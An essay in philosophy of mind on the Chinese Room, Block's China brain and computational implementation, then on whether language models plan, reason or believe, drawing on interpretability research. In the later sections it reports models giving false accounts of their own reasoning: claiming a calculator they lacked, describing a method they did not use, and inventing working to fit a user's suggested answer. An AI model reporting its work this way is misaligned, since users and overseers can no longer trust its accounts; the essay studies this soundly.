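### The Chinese Room

Someone who thinks that the right program would make a computer think can agree with Block and say that looking things up in a table is the wrong program. The American philosopher John Searle offered an argument meant to apply to every program. His *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) takes as its example a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, but the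 program can answer that he did not, because it stores information about what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle imagined that he was locked in a room, doing the program's work by hand. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters across batches and for handing some characters back. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers. After some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

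The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then there is a program such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

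Critics who give what Searle called the systems reply say that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the rules, the stored characters and the scrap paper. The man in the room is only one part of it, like a computer's central processor. Margaret Boden made the point in Ryle's terms in 1988, when she accused Searle of a category mistake. She argued that people understand English and their brains enable them to, so it is a mistake to look for the understanding in the brain, or in the man who stands in for it.

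Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would still not understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that the system could not understand it either, since the whole system would then be only a part of him.

This last step is doubtful. The philosopher Jack Copeland notes that modules in our brains help us to catch cricket balls by solving equations that most of us could not solve ourselves. The philosopher David Cole imagines people outside the room asking questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle or draw on his beliefs and memories. So if running the program does create a mind that understands Chinese, it is not Searle's, and we should not expect him to notice it. These replies block Searle's inference, but they give no reason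 to believe that such a mind exists.

Ryle would have agreed with Searle that the man who has memorised the rules does not know Chinese, but his reason would have been that the man lacks most of the abilities that go with knowing it. The man can write an excellent reply to a Chinese note saying that the building is on fire, but he will not run. He can't translate the note or tell a child what it says. We can establish that he lacks these abilities without asking what it feels like to be him.

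### Giving the room a body

The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see with and limbs to act with, so that it can connect the Chinese word for "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle answered that he could be inside the robot too. Some of the characters he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the robot's legs, but he wouldn't know this and would still only be matching shapes. He added that anyone who gives the robot reply has already admitted that understanding requires more than a program, namely causal relations with the outside world.

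Searle was right that the robot reply admits a program alone is not enough for understanding, but this counts only against people who claim that it is. Functionalists had always included inputs and outputs in their definitions. The other half of his answer asks again whether the man inside understands, but the claim was about the robot. If the robot is given a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire, it will leave and warn the people it meets.

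Searle admitted that if a robot behaved like us over a wide enough range, we could not resist crediting it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would stop doing so if we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he did not understand. Someone who accepts the causal thesis should not stop for that reason. She will want to know whether the shuffling makes the robot's beliefs, goals and plans affect one another in the right ways.

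### Two senses of "causal powers"

A third group of critics proposed a program that would copy the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves according to a rule book. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they would copy only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's "causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states". Intentional states are about something, as a belief may be about hamburgers. He held that only something with causal powers equal to the brain's could have such states.

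Searle's conclusion and the causal thesis both make mentality depend on causal powers, but in different senses. Searle meant the brain's power to *produce understanding*, which he compared with the power of living things to produce milk or, by photosynthesis, sugar. In the causal thesis, a causal power is a process's power to *affect behaviour and other processes*, as the robot's route search affects its motor controller.

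Because of this ambiguity, each side can accept the other's sentence in its own sense:

- Searle says that a machine can understand only if it has the causal powers of a brain. A functionalist can agree, and add that the relevant powers are the ways in which the brain's processes affect one another and the body. A computer could have those.
- The functionalist says that processes in a running computer have causal powers. Searle can agree that they affect the printer and one another. He wrote that a program, when it runs, has the power "to produce the next stage of the formalism". He would deny that this produces any understanding.

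Searle's view that causal powers are essential therefore does not support the causal thesis. The fact that a program has no effects when considered apart from any machine is not a reason to reject the thesis either, because the thesis concerns the running process, which does have effects.

Searle and defenders of the causal thesis disagree about whether understanding is something further that the right processes produce. Searle thinks a process could have all the effects that understanding has and still not produce understanding. On the causal thesis, understanding consists in the right processes, just as a waltz consists in a couple making the right movements together.

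Searle's position is difficult to apply in practice. He allowed that Martians might understand things even though their brains were made of some other material, and he called this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could occur without chlorophyll. Chemists can investigate the photosynthesis question by testing for sugar, but Searle described no test for understanding beyond examining what the Martians do and how their brains work, and the computer might pass both kinds of test.

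### Do simulated processes have real effects?

Searle also argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and that a simulated fire does not burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

Events inside a weather simulation have real effects. The electrical state that stands for low pressure helps cause the one that stands for rain, and both affect the picture on the screen. But these states don't have the effects that make something rain, such as wetting the ground. Simulations of some other processes do have the effects that matter. A pocket calculator simulated on a large computer really does give the sum of two numbers. If engineers run the delivery robot's route search on a simulated chip and connect it to the motor, the robot gets to the pharmacy.

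Whether a simulation of planning is planning therefore depends on whether planning is more like raining or more like adding. The rainstorm example cannot settle this. The calculator cannot either, because Searle would say that the "4" on its display means four only to the people who use it. Similarly, he could accept that the route search makes the robot's wheels turn but deny that anything in the robot is *about* the pharmacy. This is the old problem of what makes the robot's map a map, which functionalists have yet to solve.

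A functionalist also does not have to accept every simulation of a mind as a mind. Block describes a robot with a computer that contains a description of your psychology. Somebody asks who your favourite philosopher is, and you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". When the robot hears the same question, its computer deduces from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and makes the robot say it. Block doubts that the robot has thought what you thought. He would defend this doubt by saying that the causal relations among the robot's states do not mirror those among yours. His doubt is about this sort of simulation, and he held that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent.

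### The population of China

In 1978 Block had already described a system whose states do stand in the right relations, but he doubted that those relations were enough. Suppose that a table like the one for the drinks machine, but vastly larger, describes how you pass from one mental state to another. Block imagines that the government of China persuades a billion people to carry out the table for an hour. Each has a two-way radio, and satellites display a letter showing the system's current state. One person's whole job might be to wait until the letter is G and a certain input arrives, then send a certain output and have the letter changed to M. The radios connect these people to an artificial body, which moves and speaks as you would.

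The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which each citizen imitates one nerve cell by calling the people on a list whenever his own phone rings. This version fits the causal thesis better because many processes happen at once and affect one another, as in a brain.

Suppose somebody now damages the body's hand, and the system goes into the state that functionalists identify with pain. The individual citizens are not in pain, and it is hard to believe that the population as a whole is. If it isn't, pain is something other than that state. Block called this the absent qualia argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a burn hurts.

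If a machine could meet the test and still lack a mind, that would be a serious difficulty for functionalism, because functionalists define a mental state only by its relations to other things. Block asks us to suppose that our whole theory of pain is that skin damage causes it, that it causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry causes a wrinkled brow. Anyone could build a machine with artificial skin, a tape recording of "ouch", a movable brow and two internal states related in this way. The machine would satisfy the definition without feeling anything. A functionalist has to believe that a machine satisfying a sufficiently detailed theory would feel pain.

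Ryle does no better at explaining pain. Block paraphrases him as holding that to say someone is in pain is only to say what she would do. This doesn't fit Ryle's treatment of a twinge as an occurrence, but calling a twinge an occurrence doesn't tell us what it is. He also can't explain pain by learning and readiness, as he explained recognising a tune, because people don't learn to have pains.

### Is the doubt about China reliable?

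Functionalists have mostly replied by questioning our reaction to the example. They point out that a brain does not look like it could feel pain either. Block accepts this, but says we know that brains can feel pain because we have brains and feel pain, and we have no such knowledge about populations. He also denies that the body's screams are evidence of pain. He argues that the best explanation is that somebody designed the system to scream when you would.

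The last point only removes one reason for thinking that the system is in pain. It gives no reason for thinking that it is not. The designers' intentions explain why the system exists in this form, but the state caused by damage to its hand is still what makes it scream today.

The American philosopher William Lycan suggested that we overlook the whole because we focus on its parts. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's brain, you would see particles bouncing about and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with an experience. Cole tells a similar story in which each of his own nerve cells is conscious. The cells would find it implausible that together they produce somebody who understands English. Block replied to Lycan with a variant that has no crowd to distract us, because one person does everything by looking up each state in a table on the wall.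 But he conceded that Lycan's story changes people's reactions, and that this shows how easily such reactions shift.

Hilary Putnam, thinking of swarms of bees, had tried to rule out such cases by stipulating that nothing can feel pain if it consists of parts that each have the kind of organisation needed for feeling pain. Block answered with a story about a distant region where tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like our electrons and protons. You settle there, and eat and breathe matter made of these ships until your body consists mainly of them. Your nerve cells work just as before, so it is hard to believe that you would have stopped feeling pain. This seems a decisive objection to the stipulation, which was in any case made up to exclude awkward examples.

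A functionalist can also concede part of the objection. Block said that the doubt was strongest for states with a felt quality, and the population of China is a much less convincing counterexample when the state in question is planning. If the body crossed an unfamiliar city and changed its route at a closed bridge because several routes had been compared through the calls between citizens, it would be odd to deny that the system was planning. The causal thesis could then be true of planning and reasoning but false of pain.

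Perceiving falls somewhere between them. On Ryle's later view of sensation, a machine might perceive without feeling anything. Many philosophers would answer that seeing a cat involves an experience of how the cat looks, and the example raises the same doubt about whether the machine has that experience as about whether it feels pain. Understanding is disputed too. Searle came to connect it closely with consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who rejects this connection could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness.

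### When does a physical system really run a program?

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about which program a thing is running. Searle doubted this in 1980, remarking that everything is a digital computer under some description and complaining that even a stomach could count as processing information. Shagrir describes two later and stronger claims. In 1988 Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system (one exposed to outside influences) realises every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, like the drinks machine. In 1992 Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. As Shagrir explains, such claims imply that a rock has the same functional organisation as a human being. The rock would then have a mind if that organisation were enough for one.

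A simplified version of the trick matches the delivery robot's search to a rock warming in the sun. While the robot is choosing a route, its search generates a possibility, rejects it, generates another and stores that one. Over four seconds, the rock passes through four slightly different physical states, one each second, which we can call r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define "generating" as being in r1 or r3, "rejecting" as being in r2, and "storing" as being in r4, then the rock has also generated, rejected, generated and stored. Since we can choose the definitions after the event, we could match the rock to any other sequence of four steps just as easily.

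The philosopher David Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He accepted that Putnam had exposed a gap, because nobody had properly explained what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. A 2009 summary with the same title lists two objections to Putnam's proof. The first is that the proof relies on unnatural physical states that are arbitrary lists of alternatives, such as "r1 or r3". The second is that Putnam's system does not satisfy the right kind of conditionals about how it passes from one state to the next.

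The second, more important objection is that an automaton's table covers what the machine would do from every state and with every input, including those that never occur. If somebody had closed the other corridor, the robot would have rejected the second route as well. But if a cloud had covered the sun, the rock would have gone into some other physical state that our definitions do not mention. We have matched the rock to a record of one run of the program, which is much easier than finding something that runs it. Chalmers argues that once we require the right conditionals, implementing a given automaton "places a very strong constraint on the system". Walls and stomachs will not satisfy that constraint for any interesting program.

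Block had relied on the same idea in 1978. He argued that a system's organisation at a given time includes what it *would* do then if its inputs or states were different, so even a system that lasted for an instant could have such an organisation. He was answering a possible objection that the population of China cannot share your organisation in a single hour, since that organisation also determines how you would react to a week of reading nothing but *Reader's Digest*.

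The conditionals have to cover what happens inside the system as well as its outputs. Block's talking machine would reply sensibly to anything the questioner typed, so it satisfies all the conditionals about conversation. It fails the conditionals about reasoning, because no change to one of its states would alter the others the way a change of belief alters a person's conclusions.

The computer scientist Mark Bishop disputes this answer in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002). He replaces Putnam's claim with a weaker one, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program, and he thinks this is enough to make his case. Suppose an engineer disconnects, one at a time, all the circuits that the robot's search will not use today. Everything that actually happens in the robot stays the same, so it is hard to see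 how disconnecting a circuit that was doing nothing could remove a mental process.

A machine can meet the behavioural or causal test for planning and still not be planning. If an engineer has removed everything that would have let a robot's search produce a different route, the robot is no longer choosing a route, although its wheels turn just as before. Ryle would not have found this strange, since a careful driver differs from a careless one partly in what he would have done if a donkey had appeared. It is harder to say the same about pain, because whether something hurts now seems to depend on what is happening now. It is hard to believe that a burn would stop hurting because somebody had disconnected a part that was not in use.

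## Do language models plan, reason, perceive or believe by these standards?

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers. It updates these lists through many layers of calculation, using information from earlier tokens. It then uses the last list to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal settings, or weights, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. They then adjust the weights so that people, or other AI systems, rate its answers more highly. The weights normally stay fixed during a conversation.

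### Belief with and without experience

*Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, by Eric Schwitzgebel, applies an account of belief descended from Ryle's to robots and language models. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. Schwitzgebel calls these dispositions behavioural, phenomenal (to have conscious experiences) and cognitive (to enter further mental states, for example by drawing a conclusion), respectively. Nobody could list all the dispositions that go with the belief, and each has exceptions. For instance, the believer might wear the dungarees to put off an unwanted suitor.

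Ryle had already said that people show their beliefs by inferring and imagining as well as by acting. But Schwitzgebel also suggests using Lewis's method to eliminate all the cognitive terms together, which would leave a definition that mentions only behaviour and experience, something Ryle never offered. Schwitzgebel also thinks that a believer's past doesn't matter, whereas Ryle held that recognising or heeding something requires past learning.

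Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism because it makes belief depend entirely on facts near the surface. He counts experience as part of the surface, but not brain states or the low-level organisation of a program. He argues for this by imagining two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both react to plaid dungarees in all the ways described, although their brains work quite differently. If we said that Trina "believes" the dungarees are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a word for what they have in common, since that is what we care about when we choose a birthday present. Schwitzgebel thinks we already use "believe" for this.

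This is a good argument about friends and presents, but it is less convincing about Block's talking machine, which looks up every reply in a stored list. Schwitzgebel could deny that the machine believes anything on the grounds that it presumably feels nothing, or that its abilities run out after an hour. But he could not object to the list itself, because the list is part of the machine's deep organisation.

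On this account, something with no experiences could at best be a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems have any. He therefore proposes a new term, "belief\*", for belief without any commitment to experience. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

- it consistently gives that answer when someone asks;
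- it usually writes things that fit with it when the subject comes up indirectly;
- it rarely denies it, claims not to know it or denies something that obviously follows from it;
- it usually draws the obvious conclusions from it, together with its other beliefs\*, when they matter to what it is writing;
- all this stays fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes would not choose unless pressed. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models probably had no beliefs\* about such matters, although they did much better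 with common knowledge such as the capital of France.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may well get cobalt right. Examples like these also count against particular beliefs\* rather than all of them. A person who had never thought about whether waffles are better than eggs might also answer differently on different days, but we would not conclude that she had no beliefs at all.

Schwitzgebel also replies that belief is a matter of degree, because someone can have some of the relevant dispositions and lack others. This is different from being unsure, since a man may be steadily 60 per cent confident that it will rain and all his behaviour may fit that. Ryle's skater is an in-between case because what he says about the ice does not fit what he does. Schwitzgebel thinks we should attribute a belief\* to a model whenever the fit is good enough for our purposes. A traveller can reasonably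 say that a model knows the capital of France, even if somebody could talk it into denying this.

Schwitzgebel has treated in-between cases as an advantage of his account over representationalism, the view that a belief is a stored inner representation. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his changes to the older dispositional theory do not succeed. A representationalist can also allow for some in-between cases. She could say that the skater is hard to classify because his representation of the ice guides his feet but not his speech.

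Robots can meet more of the conditions than a model that only produces text. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that leaves some pills in a drawer. Somebody moves them while it is away. At pill time the next day, the robot goes to the drawer, tells a colleague that the pills should be there, and starts searching. We would naturally say that it believed the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually stop hearing this as a figure of speech, and that the meaning of "believe" will then have changed. Such a change would not show that robots had beliefs in the present sense all along.

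### Are a model's dispositions stable enough?

Some philosophers think a believer needs inner representations as well as suitable behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider the two requirements separately. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

One of their examples is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second, much simpler program to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and its guesses were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. In another test, they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games, and the model played just as well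 in games that began with that move.

The low error rate shows only that the internal activity carries information about the board, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also require that a representation affect what the system does, and cite experiments in which models' outputs depended on their internal states. The test with the missing opening is closer to what Ryle would have wanted, because the model had to cope with games unlike those in its training.

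Goldstein and Levinstein think the most striking evidence about action comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results. Such an agent can divide a large task into smaller ones, write a list of steps, test its code and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent wants the program to work and believes that a particular file contains the error.

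Goldstein and Levinstein urge caution, and among their reasons are that the agent's goals come from the user's instructions and that it starts each session with no memory of the last one. Neither point seems decisive. Ryle's soldier fixes his bayonet because the sergeant orders it, but he still means to fix it. Someone who forgets each day's events overnight can still believe that it is raining. A more serious worry, which they take from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, is that training may have given models a patchwork of tendencies that depend on how users word their requests, rather than a coherent set of goals.

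They think this instability may be the greatest threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent. The agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday wants to win, even if Monday's agent wanted to write poetry. This would explain differences between conversations, but not why a model changes its answer within one because the user rephrased the question. The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. That may be true of some models, but a defender of this reply needs separate evidence of what the model believes. Otherwise she could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

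Goldstein and Levinstein point out that whether models have desires matters in practice, because on one influential view a being can be harmed when its desires go unsatisfied.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's claim that believing something requires being able to change your mind in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so perhaps it can't change its mind. They reply that models learn within a conversation, since they often answer better after seeing a few examples and can respond to corrections. This satisfies part of Ryle's requirement that an intelligent performer build on its successes and failures. But Ryle's mountaineer would still have his new technique on the next climb, while the model's fixed weights retain nothing from the conversation.

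### Planning a rhyme

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski criticises a study of GPT by engineers at Microsoft for treating the model as a black box. He thinks researchers need to look inside a model to find out what it represents and how it works. A defender of the causal thesis has even more reason to examine a model's inner workings.

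In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced how features affect one another in a simplified copy of the model. Because the copy is inexact, they then tested their findings on the original model by weakening some features, strengthening others and recording what changed.

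In one experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" by writing a second line that ended with "rabbit". The experiment tested whether the model had written the line word by word and found a rhyme only at the end. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model write a different line ending with "habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the feature for the rhyme instead, the line ended with "jaguar", which fits the meaning as well as "rabbit" but doesn't rhyme. The researchers also added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended with the added word. The earlier words in the line changed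 to fit it. For example, a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different method. The model was about to end a line with "the coming fight". When they replaced its internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", it wrote "morning light". The intervention changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

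By the causal thesis, this is a small but fairly good example of planning. The need for a rhyme makes certain words available, and one of them guides what the model writes on the way to the end of the line. That need plays the role of the delivery robot's goal, and the word plays the role of its stored plan. Suppressing the rhyme is like cutting the link between the robot's goal and its route search. The experiments show less clearly how the model settles on one word. It might compare "rabbit" with "habit" and reject one, as the robot rejects routes, or "rabbit" might simply be more active from the start.

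Ryle would probably have been less impressed, because a word that is already active at the line break might show only readiness, like the careful driver's readiness for the donkey, and not planning. He would have found better evidence in the coding agent, because it tries things out and changes its approach when a test fails. The causal theorist would want to know whether the agent's written list of steps guides its work. An engineer could test this by changing one step and seeing whether the agent's later actions change to match.

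Models do not always plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model had not planned or because their method missed it. They also gave the model a phrase whose initials spelled "BOMB" and asked it to put the letters together. It wrote the word, but they found no sign that it had represented the whole word beforehand. Separate processes each supported part of the word, and the model had roughly a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake such as "BOMH".

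The researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. The method also does not explain how the model determines which earlier words to draw on. Their experiments therefore show that a model can produce a line in this way, but not how often it does.

### Reasoning in two steps

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might just have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

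The model activated features for Texas, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Weakening the features for Dallas also weakened those for Texas, but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it was using this shortcut together with the two-step route.

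Gurnee and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale. They looked for internal patterns that tend to make a model say a particular word, either at once or later, by calculating how a small change in the model's state at each layer would affect its output from then on, averaged over a thousand prompts. They call these patterns, and combinations of a few of them, the J-space. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" was active, though the word had not appeared in the text. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

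They then tried 50 questions of this kind, each time replacing the unspoken step with another of the same type. The new answer became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The pattern for "ant" might already have contained some of the pattern for "6", so the researchers tested whether they were changing the answer directly by measuring how early in the layers each change had to occur to make a difference. Changes to the unspoken step took effect earlier than changes to the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as we would expect if the model uses the unspoken step to work out the answer.

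In another experiment, they split the model's representation of the unspoken step into a part in the J-space and a larger part outside it. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping the other part changed it in 28 per cent, or only 6 per cent if they held the J-space part fixed. This is good evidence that the patterns they found strongly affect the answer and do not merely accompany it.

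Ryle thought it absurd to ask how many inferences John Doe made before breakfast, but researchers can sometimes answer that sort of question about a language model. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successive layers. Ryle denied only that thinking must consist of steps that match the finished argument, so he could accept this result. But it weakens his suggestion that theorists had merely read the parts of a written argument back into the thinker.

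By Ryle's criteria, the unspoken "Texas" does not show that the model was reasoning. He would have wanted to see it use the same argument in other words and about other cities. The model also answered correctly about Oakland, which is slight evidence that it can. A causal theorist would give more weight to the experiment with California, because it shows that the answer depended on the intermediate step. She would not count the direct link from Dallas to Austin as reasoning, even if it always led to the right answer.

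Ryle also expected reasoners to have been trained and not just drilled. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that found a similar distinction inside a network. Researchers trained the network to do a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit. At first it got every sum in its training material right but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it acquired a general method, did well on the new sums and lost the part that had stored the old answers. Testing it only on the original sums would not have revealed this change.

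### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Children learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses one set of features to estimate that the answer is near 92 and another to calculate from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

The feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 is also active in tasks that don't look like sums, such as predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where the model has to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So a single process serves several purposes, which is what we should look for in genuine arithmetic if the causal thesis is right.

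When asked how it had got 95, the model answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers think it gave this answer because it learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, and nothing in its training made its explanation match its own method.

This mismatch would not have surprised Ryle, who thought that people are often wrong about themselves. The explanation about carrying the 1 shows why 95 is correct, but like one of Euclid's proofs, it need not describe how anyone reached the result. An adult who sees at once that the answer is 95 may give the same explanation to a child who asks.

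Ryle would therefore not have concluded from the mismatch that the model can't add. But he would have wanted to know whether it can use the method it described, for example by finding the mistake when a pupil forgets to carry. If it can't, it is like the boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't play. And if someone asks the question to find out what happened inside the model, the model's answer is false, however well it adds.

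The mismatch matters more on the causal thesis. A person's account of how she worked something out is normally caused in part by how she did it. If this causal link is part of what makes a process reasoning, then the model's addition lacks a link that human reasoning normally has. The link is probably not essential, since people who do sums quickly may lack it too. But anyone who wants to learn about a model's thinking by asking the model needs that link.

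Other internal states do affect what a model says about itself. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model answered. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

### Do the written steps lead to the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next word, so the steps can influence the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments from 2022 in which models did significantly better on complex problems when researchers asked them to write the steps first. These results show that writing the steps helped, but not that each answer followed from its steps.

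Lindsey and colleagues examined three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its internal activity showed it calculating the square root of 64, as it did in its written working. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of any calculation, but their method could have missed one.

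In the third example, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and suggested that the answer was 4. Because the cosine would have to be multiplied by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its written working made 0.8 look like a step towards the answer, although the model had derived it from the user's answer. Weakening the features for the 4, the 5 or the division made the model less likely to write 0.8.

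A model that works backwards from a suggested answer is much like a pupil who looks up the answer at the back of the book and then invents some working. Ryle and the causal theorist would agree that neither has reasoned from the working to the answer. The causal theorist can point to the internal path from the suggested answer to the false cosine. Ryle could have judged from the model's outputs alone, because its working consistently ended at whatever answer the researchers suggested. With the square root, the model reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

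The researchers built these examples themselves and had a good idea of what they would find. Three cases can show that written reasoning may be misleading, but not how often it is.

### One representation with many uses

Unlike Block's talking machine, Sonnet 4.5 has internal states that affect its answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "France" with the pattern for "China", making the same change whatever the question. The model then gave the capital, language and continent of China instead of those of France.

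They repeated this with countries, months, animals and numbers, using sixteen kinds of question. The answer they expected became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they made the change twice as strong. The change worked best with countries and badly with numbers. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or it doesn't use the patterns for number words. The method can only find concepts named by a single token, so it may miss a good deal.

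The researchers compare the J-space to a "global workspace". According to the neuroscientific theory of that name, most brain processes work separately, but a few items at a time become available to many of them at once. This fits the part of the causal thesis about effects on other mental processes. Several of the model's answers also depend on one state, which gives a causal version of Ryle's remark that a skater's warnings and inferences are connected.

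Some abilities do not depend on that state. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French". The model then identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Over eight passages, the change affected nearly all the answers about the language and almost none of the continuations.

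The altered model's answers suggest that it believes the passage is in French, but its continuation of the passage suggests that it believes the passage is in Spanish. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case, like the skater whose words and actions conflict. A causal theorist can add that one state controls the answers while other processes control the continuation. That explains the conflict better than saying only that the dispositions are mixed, but it doesn't tell us which, if either, is the belief.

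When the researchers also suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns at each point in the text, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Anthropic puts this more strongly in its summary, writing that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, sets out to reproduce a small example on an openly available model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, report that the researchers changed their study while it was in progress, partly in response to questions from the two of them.

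### Perceiving text and pictures

A model that detects a French sentence in a Spanish passage is a little like Ryle's listener, who notices a wrong note in "Lillibullero". It learned in training how Spanish continues, and it responds when the passage continues differently. It appears to do this without first classifying the passage as Spanish in the J-space, since exchanging the pattern there makes no difference. Ryle thought people spot misprints in a similar way.

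In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read passages whose lines were all about the same length. When it continued a passage, it started new lines in roughly the right places, but no patterns for numbers appeared in the J-space. These patterns did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and the model answered 46 for one passage. When the researchers swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same places. So it could respond to the length of a line without being about to state it, much as a person can duck under a beam without estimating its height.

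Many people would hesitate to call any of this perceiving, because the model receives only text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that newer models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, also process pictures and represent a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in a shared form. But a correct answer about a picture doesn't prove that the model used it. If someone asks what is sitting on the mat, "a cat" is a good guess even without a picture. To rule out guessing, an experimenter has to replace the cat in the picture with a dog, ask the same question, and see whether the answer changes.

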